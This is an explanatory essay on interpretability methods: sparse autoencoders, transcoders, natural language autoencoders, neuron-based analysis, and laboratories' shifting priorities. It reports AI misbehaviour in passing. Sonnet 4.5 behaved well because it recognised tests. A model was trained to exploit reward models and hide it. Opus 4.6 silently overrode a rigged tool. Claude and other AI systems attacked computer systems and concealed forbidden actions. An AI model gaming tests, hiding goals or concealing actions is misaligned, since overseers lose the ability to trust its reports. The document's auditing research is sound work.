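For circuit tracing, researchers add the missing part of each MLP output back in as an "error node". The model's output is then exact, but nobody can trace what caused an error node. The replacement score measures how much of the influence on the output comes from the prompt through features alone. Let $\hat{A}$ contain the strength of each direct connection in the graph, scaled so that the connections into each node sum to 1. Adding up paths of every length gives

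$$B = \hat{A} + \hat{A}^2 + \hat{A}^3 + \cdots = (I - \hat{A})^{-1} - I, \qquad \text{replacement score} = \sum_{e} B_{t,e},$$

where $t$ is the output token and $e$ runs over the tokens of the prompt. A score of 1 would mean that no influence came from error nodes.

On one example prompt, Ameisen and colleagues report a score of 0.61 for a CLT and 0.37 for per-layer transcoders with the same total number of features. The share of each node's input that did not come from error nodes was nearly the same, at 0.80 and 0.78. The scores probably differ because paths are longer with per-layer transcoders. On another prompt, the average path had 2.3 steps with the CLT and 3.7 with per-layer transcoders. If each step keeps 80% of the influence with the CLT and 78% with per-layer transcoders, paths of these lengths would keep about 0.60 and 0.40 of it, close to the reported scores.

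Zhuo and colleagues got an average replacement score of 0.617 over 100 prompts on Qwen3-8B. They also found that a CLT with more active features can score higher despite a worse reconstruction, so a replacement score means little without the L0. A good average also doesn't guarantee a useful graph for every prompt. When Ameisen and colleagues asked Haiku for malware in a prompt written in scrambled letters, almost all the nodes on the scrambled text were error nodes. A safety team may care most about unusual prompts like this one.

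### Error that more features may not remove

OpenAI's scaling law for GPT-4 suggests that a bigger dictionary would only partly fix this. If the law holds, an infinitely large dictionary with 32 active features per token would still leave 20% of the variance unexplained, and one with 256 active features would leave 17%.

Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024), in *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, investigated what the missing part consists of. They collected the errors of existing SAEs for Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1 8B on about 247,000 tokens. They fitted a linear regression on 150,000 of those tokens to predict the error from the original activation, and tested it on the rest. A concept that the SAE hasn't learned yet should show up in the predictable part of the error, because the concept is a direction in the activation. They call the unpredictable part nonlinear error.

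In the middle layers of both Gemma models, wider SAEs with the same L0 had less linear error but about the same nonlinear error. At the other layers examined closely, nonlinear error fell somewhat as SAEs widened, although there were fewer SAEs to compare.

The nonlinear error doesn't seem to be harmless noise, since it damaged the model's predictions roughly in proportion to its size. It also seems to contain fewer undiscovered features than the other kind of error. When Engels and colleagues trained a new SAE on each kind, the one trained on nonlinear error left 59% of the variance unexplained, compared with 54% for the other SAE, and its features were about 5 percentage points less interpretable. These differences are modest. Expecting nonlinear error to stay constant in much larger dictionaries is an extrapolation.

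Large SAEs mostly fail on the same tokens as small ones, so a team can train a few small SAEs, separate the two kinds of error, and estimate what a large SAE would gain before paying to train one.

The newer CLT results on larger models don't settle whether the error has a floor. Zhuo and colleagues found that doubling the number of features reduced the error by about 11%, with no sign of levelling off, but they varied the number of features only fourfold. If the trend continued, halving the 27% error would take about 76 times as many features, or 90 million for a model with 8 billion parameters.

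More features can also make a dictionary less convenient to use. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Haiku completes with the word "during" and found no feature that was active on all of them. Features became more specialised as the CLT grew, and the researchers had to group related ones by hand.

### Features that change with the random seed

Training starts from random numbers, set by a "seed". If a dictionary describes something real in the model, a second run with another seed should find much the same features. Paulo and Belrose (2025) tested this in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*. They trained SAEs with different seeds on the same data in the same order, then paired their features by similarity. They counted a feature as shared if its encoder and decoder vectors both had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 with those of the same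 feature in the other SAE.

On Pythia 160M, a small open model, two SAEs with 32,768 features shared 42% of them. On Llama 3 8B, SAEs with 131,000 features shared only 30%. More training increased the overlap, but larger SAEs had less of it. Among nine SAEs trained on Pythia, about 35% of the features in a typical one appeared in none of the others. Many of these were easy to interpret, including one for abbreviated country names in Supreme Court citations.

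A missing feature is weak evidence that the model lacks a concept, since another training run might find it. Features from SAEs with ReLU and a sparsity penalty overlapped more across runs than features from TopK SAEs, so TopK may give less repeatable features even though its reconstruction is better.

*Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues, 2026) found that stable features carry most of the information needed for reconstruction and prediction, while unstable ones have little effect individually and mostly respond to rare surface patterns in text. The unstable features also cover similar low-dimensional regions of the activation from run to run, although each SAE divides those regions differently. A buyer can rely more on findings that use stable features, but identifying them means paying for at least two training runs.

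### Random baselines

Repeating the run doesn't show whether the usual quality scores measure anything useful. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin et al., 2026) first tested SAEs on artificial activations whose true features were known. Each activation had 100 dimensions and combined about 20 of 3,200 features, some much rarer than others. Each SAE had exactly 3,200 features, enough to represent all the true ones, and the correct L0. Four types of SAE explained about 71% of the variance, but three of them recovered only 7–9% of the true features, and the fourth, TopK, recovered 43%. The SAEs found almost exclusively the most common features.

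Korznikov and colleagues then trained SAEs on Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3 8B with some parts held at or near random values. One baseline kept the decoder vectors fixed, another kept the encoder vectors fixed, and a third trained the decoder vectors but kept their cosine similarity to their starting values at 0.8 or more.

| Measure | Baselines | Fully trained SAEs |
|---|---|---|
| Variance explained | 0.79 | 0.85 |
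| Interpretability, scored by a language model | 0.87 | 0.90 |
| Finding a concept from a few features | 0.69 | 0.72 |
| Editing one fact without changing others | 0.73 | 0.72 |

These baselines are only partly random, because each still trains the other half of the SAE. A decoder vector held to a cosine similarity of 0.8 can also still learn, since up to 36% of its squared length can point in a new direction. The test shows that good scores don't prove an SAE has found the model's own features, but it doesn't show that trained SAEs are no better than chance. Each SAE took about 12 hours on one A100 chip, so a team can afford to run the same baselines on a small model before a large purchase.

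### Transcoders, SAEs and neurons

EleutherAI's *Transcoders Beat Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability* (2025) found that transcoders generally had higher interpretability scores than SAEs with the same number of features and the same reconstruction error. The same was true of skip transcoders, which add a direct linear path from the MLP's input to its output.

*Sparse Transformer* (2026) found a similar result on a model built so that the true features of its MLPs are known. Transcoders outperformed SAEs on every measure, at two sparsity levels and with two other ways of enforcing sparsity. An SAE only has to find a sparse description of the MLP's output, while a transcoder doesn't receive that output as input and so must also learn which inputs activate each feature. However, the MLPs in this model keep only their most active neurons, just as a TopK transcoder keeps only its most active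 features, so the test may favour transcoders more than an ordinary model would.

*Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (Shabalin and Piotrowski, 2026), the latest challenge to transcoders, examined 13 open transcoders and found many features that were near-copies of a single neuron in the original MLP, with encoder and decoder vectors both closely aligned with that neuron. These "neuron features" were a minority of each dictionary and rare in early layers, but in late layers they often accounted for around half of all feature activations. The work came from Anthropic and its fellowship programme, and Shabalin also co-wrote the EleutherAI paper in favour of transcoders.

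Shabalin and Piotrowski then checked which features matched the MLP's own computation by comparing how the MLP and the transcoder respond to small changes in their input. The whole transcoder scored only about 0.3, where 1 is a perfect match. Neuron features alone scored the same, and all the other features together scored about 0.05.

In a transcoder with 32,000 features on one layer of Gemma 3 4B, about 9,800 features reappeared when the seed changed. In one with a million features, only 22,000 did. Thirty times as many features gave just over twice as many stable ones, and about half of those were neuron features. The layer has 20,480 neurons, counting positive and negative activations separately.

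Transcoders still do some things better than neurons. They reconstruct the MLP's output more accurately, and they have features for specific two-word phrases. On a test of 1,500 such phrases, the best transcoder feature responded most strongly to the right phrase 76% of the time, while the best neuron almost never did. Gemma 3 4B has no dedicated neuron for "red" at the layer Shabalin and Piotrowski studied, but its transcoder has features for it that combine two to four neurons. They aren't sure the model itself uses such features.

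They recommend that a transcoder have at least four times as many features as the layer has neurons, which in practice rules out transcoders for mixtures of experts. Most layers of DeepSeek-V3 have about 526,000 neurons across their experts, so each would need over 2 million features. The 30-million-feature CLT priced earlier would have only about 490,000 per layer. But their evidence comes mainly from per-layer transcoders on ordinary models, so applying the rule to this CLT is a guess.

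### Skipped steps in cross-layer transcoders

The loss function of CLTs causes a further problem. For example, a model might find the capital of the state containing Dallas by computing "Texas" in one layer and using that to compute "Austin" in a later layer. A CLT could instead learn one early feature for the whole question that writes "Texas" to the first of these layers and "Austin" to the second. The reconstruction could be perfect, but the graph would leave out the step from Texas to Austin.

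The sparsity penalty favors having one feature write to several layers over activating several features. It depends on the length of a feature's concatenated decoder vectors, which grows by only 41% when the feature writes to a second layer with a vector of the same length. The tanh function further reduces the resulting increase in the penalty. Activating a second feature of the same strength would double the penalty.

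The Qwen3-8B results fit this explanation. Zhuo and colleagues let training determine how the CLT's active features were divided among the layers, and the first layers got more than the low error in those layers seemed to justify. The last layer got fewer than one active feature per token on average, because features from earlier layers were already reconstructing part of its output. In two open CLTs, Shabalin and Piotrowski found that the features that wrote most to later layers were the least similar to any neuron, though they call this evidence preliminary.

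Ameisen and colleagues acknowledge the risk that a cross-layer transcoder (CLT) will skip steps the model takes. On a prompt about Copenhagen, per-layer transcoders showed Copenhagen and Denmark features reinforcing each other over several layers, while the CLT collapsed this exchange into features at the first layer. If the model does go through those layers of reinforcement, the CLT's account is wrong. But merging repeated features also reduces clutter, shortens paths, and makes it less likely that one missing feature will break a path, so a CLT may get a better replacement score because it skips steps.

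They treat each graph as a hypothesis and test it on the original model. When they switched off one feature and measured the effect on another, the size of the effect had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the graph's prediction. They also made the same changes to the original model and the traced version. One layer later, the effects had a cosine similarity of about 0.8, so they pointed in similar directions, but the differences grew considerably over further layers. Larger dictionaries did slightly worse at matching the direction of the effects and much worse at matching their size.

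A buyer can look for skipped steps by disabling neurons in a middle layer. If the answer changes but the graph shows no active feature in that layer, the CLT has probably missed a step. Even a faithful CLT doesn't show how the model computes its attention patterns. For a multiple-choice question, Haiku's graph showed that the model answered "B" because B was marked as correct, but not how the model identified B as the correct answer.

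### Training for behaviour instead of reconstruction

Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, objects to reconstruction as the goal. An SAE earns credit for reproducing whatever varies most in the activations, whether or not the model uses it, and can neglect a small signal that has a large effect on the output. *Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning* (2024) proposes training the SAE on the model's output instead. In its simplest form the loss is

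$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{e2e}} = \mathrm{KL}\big(p \,\Vert\, \hat{p}\big) + \lambda \lVert z \rVert_1 ,$$

where $p$ is the model's original prediction for the next token, $\hat{p}$ is its prediction with the SAE inserted, and KL measures how far apart they are. On GPT-2 small, SAEs trained this way preserved more of the model's performance with fewer active features.

Gao and colleagues accept that an SAE with some reconstruction error may miss the features most relevant to behaviour, so they also measured GPT-4's performance. The neuron results also support Apollo. After a small trained correction, the most active neurons reconstructed the MLP's output much less accurately than transcoders did, but preserved the model's predictions better. Some of what a transcoder learns to reconstruct apparently has little effect on the model's behaviour.

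The units of measurement affect which features an SAE finds. In *Readout Scaling Shapes Sparse Feature Recovery*, Xiao and Wilson (2026) built artificial data and scaled up some directions by up to 100 times, which makes errors along them count up to 10,000 times as much. Removing the scaling before training raised the recovery of the known features from 0.51 to 0.91. But removing it made recovery worse when they generated the features in the scaled coordinates, and in a real model nobody knows in advance which coordinates are right.

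An SAE trained to match the model's output could produce the right prediction by sending the wrong signals through later layers. Apollo's second version therefore also penalises differences in the later layers' activations. Ameisen and colleagues make their CLT reconstruct every layer for a similar reason. They hope this will keep the CLT closer to the model's own mechanisms than matching the output alone would.

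The extra compute is modest for a large SAE. Training an SAE at the middle layer of DeepSeek-V3 on the model's output would require an extra forward and backward pass through the later layers, which would add about 8% to the SAE's training compute by the earlier formulas. The engineering is harder because the language model has to run alongside the SAE throughout training, and the team can't simply shuffle stored activations.

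Apollo's other alternative is to decompose the model's parameters instead of its activations, which are only intermediate results of the computation the parameters carry out. This method looks for simple components that add up to the original parameters, with only a few needed for any given input. In principle, it would reveal mechanisms directly, without a separate network that might work differently from the model. Apollo's researchers demonstrated a first version on toy models in 2025, but it required too much compute and was too sensitive to its training settings to use on large models.

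## Checking whether cheaper methods would do the job

Whether a dictionary is worth its cost depends on the job. Cheaper methods have mostly beaten SAEs when a team already knows which concept it wants to detect, such as harmful intent, or whose effect on the model it wants to change. The evidence is more favourable to SAEs for finding out what a model is doing without knowing what to look for, but there is less of it.

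### Detecting a known concept

A linear probe, a simple classifier trained on activations from labelled examples, can detect a concept with little compute. It learns one weight for each number in the activation, so a probe on one layer of DeepSeek-V3 would have 7,168 weights. Suppose a team labels 10,000 texts of 200 tokens each. Running them through the model takes about $1.5 \times 10^{17}$ operations, and training the probe adds almost nothing. The 16-million-feature SAE from the earlier estimate would take about 370,000 times as many operations.

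The SAE could still be worth its cost if it gave a better classifier. Google DeepMind's interpretability team thought it might, because a classifier that relies on a few interpretable features should be less likely to pick up accidental patterns in its training data. *Negative Results for SAEs on Downstream Tasks* (Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, March 2025) describes the team's test of this idea on prompts with harmful intent. The team tested the classifiers on new kinds of jailbreak, which are prompts written to get around a model's safety training.

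Ordinary linear probes were nearly perfect, even on the new jailbreaks. Classifiers using about 20 SAE features did well on familiar kinds of prompt but clearly worse on the new ones, and classifiers using a single feature couldn't fit the training data. Probes trained on the SAE's reconstruction did worse than probes trained on the original activations, which suggests that the SAE had discarded some information about harmful intent. Training the SAE further on chat data closed only about half the gap.

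In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) tested SAE classifiers on 113 datasets, under difficult conditions that should have favoured SAEs: few labelled examples, unbalanced classes, wrong labels, or test data unlike the training data. SAE classifiers did better than ordinary methods on some datasets. To see whether this would help in practice, the researchers used held-out examples to pick the best classifier for each dataset, once from ordinary methods alone and once with SAE classifiers added. Adding SAEs brought no consistent improvement.

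The same researchers wanted SAEs to win, but they report in *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing* that promising results kept disappearing once they found a strong enough baseline. Newer SAE designs had lower reconstruction error without a matching improvement in probing, so a team that spends more to reduce that error may not get better classifiers.

Some earlier successes also look less impressive now. Researchers had used SAE features to remove gender bias from a classifier that guesses people's occupations, but deleting gendered words from the text worked well too. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* cites a more favourable result, though it is only a single case. When the goal was to stop a model from writing regular expressions (patterns for searching text) and there were few labelled examples, switching off SAE features worked better than the alternatives.

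### Steering

In *AxBench* (2025), Wu and colleagues compared ways of getting Gemma 2 models to include a given concept in their answers. A language model scored each answer from 0 to 2, according to whether it included the concept, followed the instruction and read fluently. Asking for the concept in the prompt averaged about 0.9. LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that trains a small set of extra parameters, averaged about 0.6. Steering with SAE features, which changes a model's behaviour by altering its activations, averaged under 0.2.

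Wu and colleagues chose SAE features by their existing labels, which can be wrong. In *Steering LLMs?*, Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) used a supervised method to select and relabel the features, and SAE steering then performed nearly as well as LoRA. But LoRA had scored below prompting, and a team that needs supervision to choose its features loses one of the advantages of an SAE. Jørgensen and Hansen also found that a low L0 may not be crucial for steering. If so, a team that only wants to steer has little reason to train several versions of each SAE with different L0s, as Google DeepMind did for Gemma Scope.

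Anthropic raised a model's accuracy on multiple-choice questions from 48.1% to 93% by steering a single refusal feature (*Circuits Updates*, November 2025). The model's reaction to harmful subject matter had been interfering with its answers, and researchers traced the problem to that feature. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026) suggests that a feature's connections to later parts of the model predict whether steering with it will change behaviour, which could save a team from trying features one by one.

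In the best-known comparison on a frontier model, SAEs did no better than a simple steering vector. Before releasing Claude Sonnet 4.5, Anthropic found that the model's rate of misaligned behaviour in existing tests had fallen to 0%. The model had become much better at recognising tests and was behaving well to pass them. When researchers subtracted a steering vector for awareness of being tested from the activations, the rate rose to about 8%. According to Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, published at the end of 2025, SAEs did not beat the best vector, which came from a single pair of contrasting prompts and took two short runs of the model to compute.

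### Finding what nobody was looking for

Training a probe requires labeled examples, so nobody can train one for a concept they haven't thought of. Google DeepMind still considers SAEs a powerful tool for discovering such concepts. Its examples include features showing whether a model knows facts about a person or place, evidence that models plan ahead, and the extraction of a hidden goal.

In a 2025 exercise at Anthropic, Marks and colleagues trained a model to exploit the flaws of reward models, the systems that score answers during training, and to hide that it was doing so. Four teams then investigated the model without knowing its goal. Three found it, using SAEs, behavioural tests and searches of the training data. The fourth could only send the model prompts, and failed. The result shows that SAEs can help, but the successful teams also had the training data, and searching that data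 by meaning, which costs far less than training an SAE, proved a good baseline.

Anthropic also used SAEs in the Sonnet 4.5 audit to compare how strongly features responded before and after post-training, according to the model's system card. Features for fake or suspicious content were among those that responded more strongly afterward, which helped to show that training had made the model more aware of tests. A probe could have measured this change only if someone had already suspected it.

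In a commercial use of SAEs, Goodfire built classifiers on SAE features for the Japanese internet company Rakuten to detect personal information in customers' messages. These classifiers are much cheaper to run than a language model that reads every message. But an ordinary linear probe would be just as cheap to run, and detecting personal information is a known task, so the project provides little evidence about whether SAEs help discover anything unknown.

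None of these cases compares the methods at equal cost. A fair test would give two groups of auditors the same budget and let one spend it on a dictionary and the other on data searches, behavioural tests and probes. It would also have to cover several audits of the same model, because a team pays for a dictionary once and can reuse it in each later audit.

### Describing activations in prose

Since May 2026, SAEs have had a direct competitor for discovery. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, replace the list of active features with a written description. A natural language autoencoder (NLA) has two parts, both made from copies of the language model under study. The verbaliser receives an activation and writes a few short paragraphs about it. The reconstructor reads only those paragraphs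 and tries to rebuild the activation. If $x$ is the activation and $t$ the text, training minimises

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{NLA}} = \mathbb{E}\,\lVert x - \mathrm{Reconstructor}(t) \rVert_2^2, \qquad t \sim \mathrm{Verbaliser}(x).$$

The verbaliser writes nonsense without initial training, so the researchers first fine-tune it and the reconstructor on summaries that Claude Opus 4.5 wrote of the text leading up to each activation. After this stage, the NLA typically explains 30–40% of the variance. Reinforcement learning then rewards the verbaliser for descriptions that lead to an accurate reconstruction, while the reconstructor learns by ordinary regression. The finished NLAs explain 60–80% of the variance. The improvement is roughly linear in the logarithm of the number of training steps, so each further gain of the same size takes several times as much training.

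We can roughly estimate the compute needed to train a natural language autoencoder on DeepSeek-V3. *How Robust Are Natural Language Autoencoders*, an outside replication on Qwen, reports that the original training for the open models used 100,000 documents. The replication explained 70% of the variance with only 20,000. Suppose training uses ten activations from each of 100,000 documents, and the verbaliser writes eight descriptions of 150 tokens for each activation. For each token, writing takes 2 operations per active parameter, updating the verbaliser takes about 6, and training the reconstructor, which has two-thirds of the layers, takes about 4. The total is $5.3 \times 10^{20}$ operations, or 1% of the compute for the one-layer SAE.

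The NLA's main drawback is the compute needed to use it. Generating a 150-token description takes about 50 times as many operations as finding an activation's active features with that SAE. An NLA is therefore better suited to inspecting selected passages, while a team that wants to scan billions of tokens should favor an SAE. Training the NLA also requires enough memory to fine-tune the whole model. At 16 bytes per parameter, its two parts would need about 18 terabytes, compared with 3.7 for the SAE.

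Anthropic used NLAs in its audit of Claude Opus 4.6 before release. An early version of the model sometimes answered English prompts in Russian. The NLA descriptions suggested that the model had fixated on the idea that the user's first language was Russian, which led researchers to faulty training data that paired prompts translated into English with untranslated responses. In another case, a calculator tool had been rigged to return 492 instead of the correct 491, and the model reported 491 without mentioning the conflict. The NLA's explanation was that the model had worked out the answer beforehand. An attribution graph built from dictionary features, which served as a check on the newer method, supported this explanation.

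NLAs need such checks because their descriptions often contain false claims. A description may correctly identify Korean historical records as the subject and then name a source that the text never mentions. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues trust broad themes more than details, and give more weight to claims that recur across several tokens. *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap* objects that nobody can trace which part of an activation produced a given sentence, and that the verbaliser may invent the thoughts an auditor is looking for. An NLA doesn't split the model's computation into parts, so it can't replace a CLT for tracing circuits.

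Automated auditors with NLAs found the cause of the hidden-goal model's misbehaviour more often than auditors with the baseline tools, and could succeed without the training data. This is better evidence that NLAs help with discovery than the original exercise gave for SAEs, because auditors in that exercise could search the training data.

### Reading neurons without a dictionary

Neurons need no extra training. Researchers turned to dictionaries because most neurons seemed to respond to unrelated things. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an essay Goodfire published in October 2026, Nick Cammarata argues that this was largely a mistake. He had started the OpenAI project in which GPT-4 explained few of GPT-2's neurons well. Using better tools and a modern model, Qwen3-32B, he now estimates that about 90% of "neuron poles" (the positive or negative side of a neuron's activation) have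 one main job.

Cammarata attributes most of the remaining mixtures to growth rather than superposition. One neuron that detected the letter pair "iy" came to detect "diy" and then "do it yourself", which doesn't contain that pair. Someone who saw only the first and last stages would think the neuron had two unrelated jobs. He also retrained InceptionV1, the vision model behind some of the classic evidence for superposition, with architectural improvements but the same size and training data. The share of neurons in its last layer that were easy to interpret rose from almost none to 99–100%. He calls all this a working hypothesis, and the 90% figure depends on what counts as one job and on the cutoff below which he ignores activations.

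Goodfire's *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) followed with measurements on Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model. Switching off the weakest 92.2% of expert neurons on each token raised the model's loss by only 2.9%. Research agents then wrote descriptions of individual neurons. Given only a description, a language model could distinguish passages that activate the neuron from random text with 95% accuracy, though this is an easy test. Token-by-token predictions of the neuron's strong activations repaired 73% of the repairable damage from removing it.

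inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, applied the same limit of 2.9% to 23 open models. Larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons but a larger number. In Gemma 3, the share fell from 37.9% to 21.5% between the smallest and largest models, while the number rose from about 14,000 to 286,000 per token. Goodfire had also left one expert that is always active untouched. Counting it raises the share of neurons kept in Goodfire's test from 7.8% to about 18%.

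Nobody can read 286,000 neurons for one token, whereas the CLT on Claude 3.5 Haiku had 235 active features. But the CLT left a fifth of the variance unexplained, so the two counts are not for the same level of accuracy. Explaining one behaviour may also take far fewer neurons than preserving all of the model's behaviours. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found that about 100 neurons were enough to control a model's choice between singular and plural verbs, and that circuits made of neurons were as sparse as circuits made of SAE features.

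Shone and Dunlap (2026) tested neurons on safety tasks in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*. Neurons generally detected harmful text better than keyword or similarity search, but usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. A probe is therefore still the better detector for a known concept if labels are available. Steering models with neurons worked about as well as steering with trained methods, and neurons also helped an auditor find hidden behaviours in fine-tuned models.

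Their companion piece, *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, looks at what neurons add to the model's output. One neuron in Llama 3.1 8B responds to both the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and the Gospel of John. These seem unrelated, but in both cases the neuron adds the name "John". In the cases Shone and Dunlap sampled, a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less.

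Using neurons instead of CLT features would save the million dollars or more needed to train the CLT, but the neurons would still need descriptions. DeepSeek-V3 has about 30 million neurons, as many as the CLT in the earlier example had features, so labelling each one once would cost the same $60,000. Having agents run experiments on every neuron would cost more.

The Jacobian lens is another cheap option. It estimates how changes in an activation affect the model's later output, then lists the words that the activation makes the model more likely to produce. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, present an improved version that more reliably shows the intermediate steps of a model's reasoning. The lens uses one matrix per layer. For DeepSeek-V3, each matrix would contain 51 million numbers, compared with 229 billion parameters in the one-layer SAE. The lens may be less useful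 for concepts that no single word expresses, because its output is a list of tokens.

### Changing priorities at the laboratories

In 2024, scaling SAEs to larger models was one of the two main goals of Google DeepMind's interpretability team. After the harmful-intent results of March 2025, the team made fundamental SAE research a lower priority. By the end of that year, it had replaced complete reverse-engineering with "pragmatic" interpretability as its main aim. This approach involves choosing a safety problem, finding a task that measures progress on it, and trying the simplest methods first. The team thinks it would have learned much faster in 2024 if it had tested SAEs on such tasks instead of trying to improve reconstruction and sparsity.

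The team judged that SAEs weren't useful enough to justify how much the field was investing in them, but it did not call them useless, and it released Gemma Scope 2 after announcing the change. Its leader, Neel Nanda, went further in an interview with Robert Wiblin. According to the interview's summary, the most ambitious vision of the field is probably dead.

Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, had long doubted mechanistic interpretability. In *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (2025), he and Laura Hiscott argued that years of work had produced little of practical use. They doubted that anyone could compress a terabyte of parameters into an explanation short enough for a person to understand. They preferred to study high-level patterns in activations, much as psychologists study behaviour without tracking every neuron. Hendrycks, in a comment on *A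 Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, called the outcome entirely foreseeable and blamed the field's deference to a few prominent researchers.

Another commenter objected to judging research by its expected payoff, because Newton and Darwin could not have predicted how their theories would change the world. That is a reason to fund some basic research, but it doesn't show that larger dictionaries are the best use of the money. *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap* objects more specifically that comparisons with cheap methods favor whatever scores well on a task, even if it adds nothing to anyone's understanding of the model. This objection doesn't apply to a buyer who wants a working detector.

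Leo Gao, who led OpenAI's study of SAE scaling, personally still thinks researchers should aim for full understanding, partly because it would help them debug models. In his recent work, he trains models with simpler circuits instead of training larger dictionaries. OpenAI has also held talks with Goodfire about an acquisition or partnership. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, was particularly interested in Cammarata's work during the talks, according to The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman’s Eye*.

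Anthropic announced its own change on December 3, 2026, in *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026). The team used to focus mainly on fully understanding models by decomposing them into interpretable parts. Over the past year it has moved towards research likely to help safety work immediately or within 6 to 18 months, and towards describing what models are thinking at other levels of detail. One reason is that newer models can do more reasoning without writing it down, so their outputs may reveal less. Another is the need to explain why Claude and other AI systems have attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions.

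The update explains which problems the team now puts first, but it isn't evidence that Anthropic has stopped using dictionaries. Dictionaries could still help with such investigations, as they did in the Opus 4.6 audit. In June 2026, researchers in Anthropic's fellowship programme were still developing a new kind of SAE that averages over a whole turn of conversation, and Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026) called SAEs a valuable tool. Neuronpedia has also continued to add SAEs. Lin and Chanin (2026) announced more of them in *Natural Language Autoencoders*, the post that introduced NLAs to the site.
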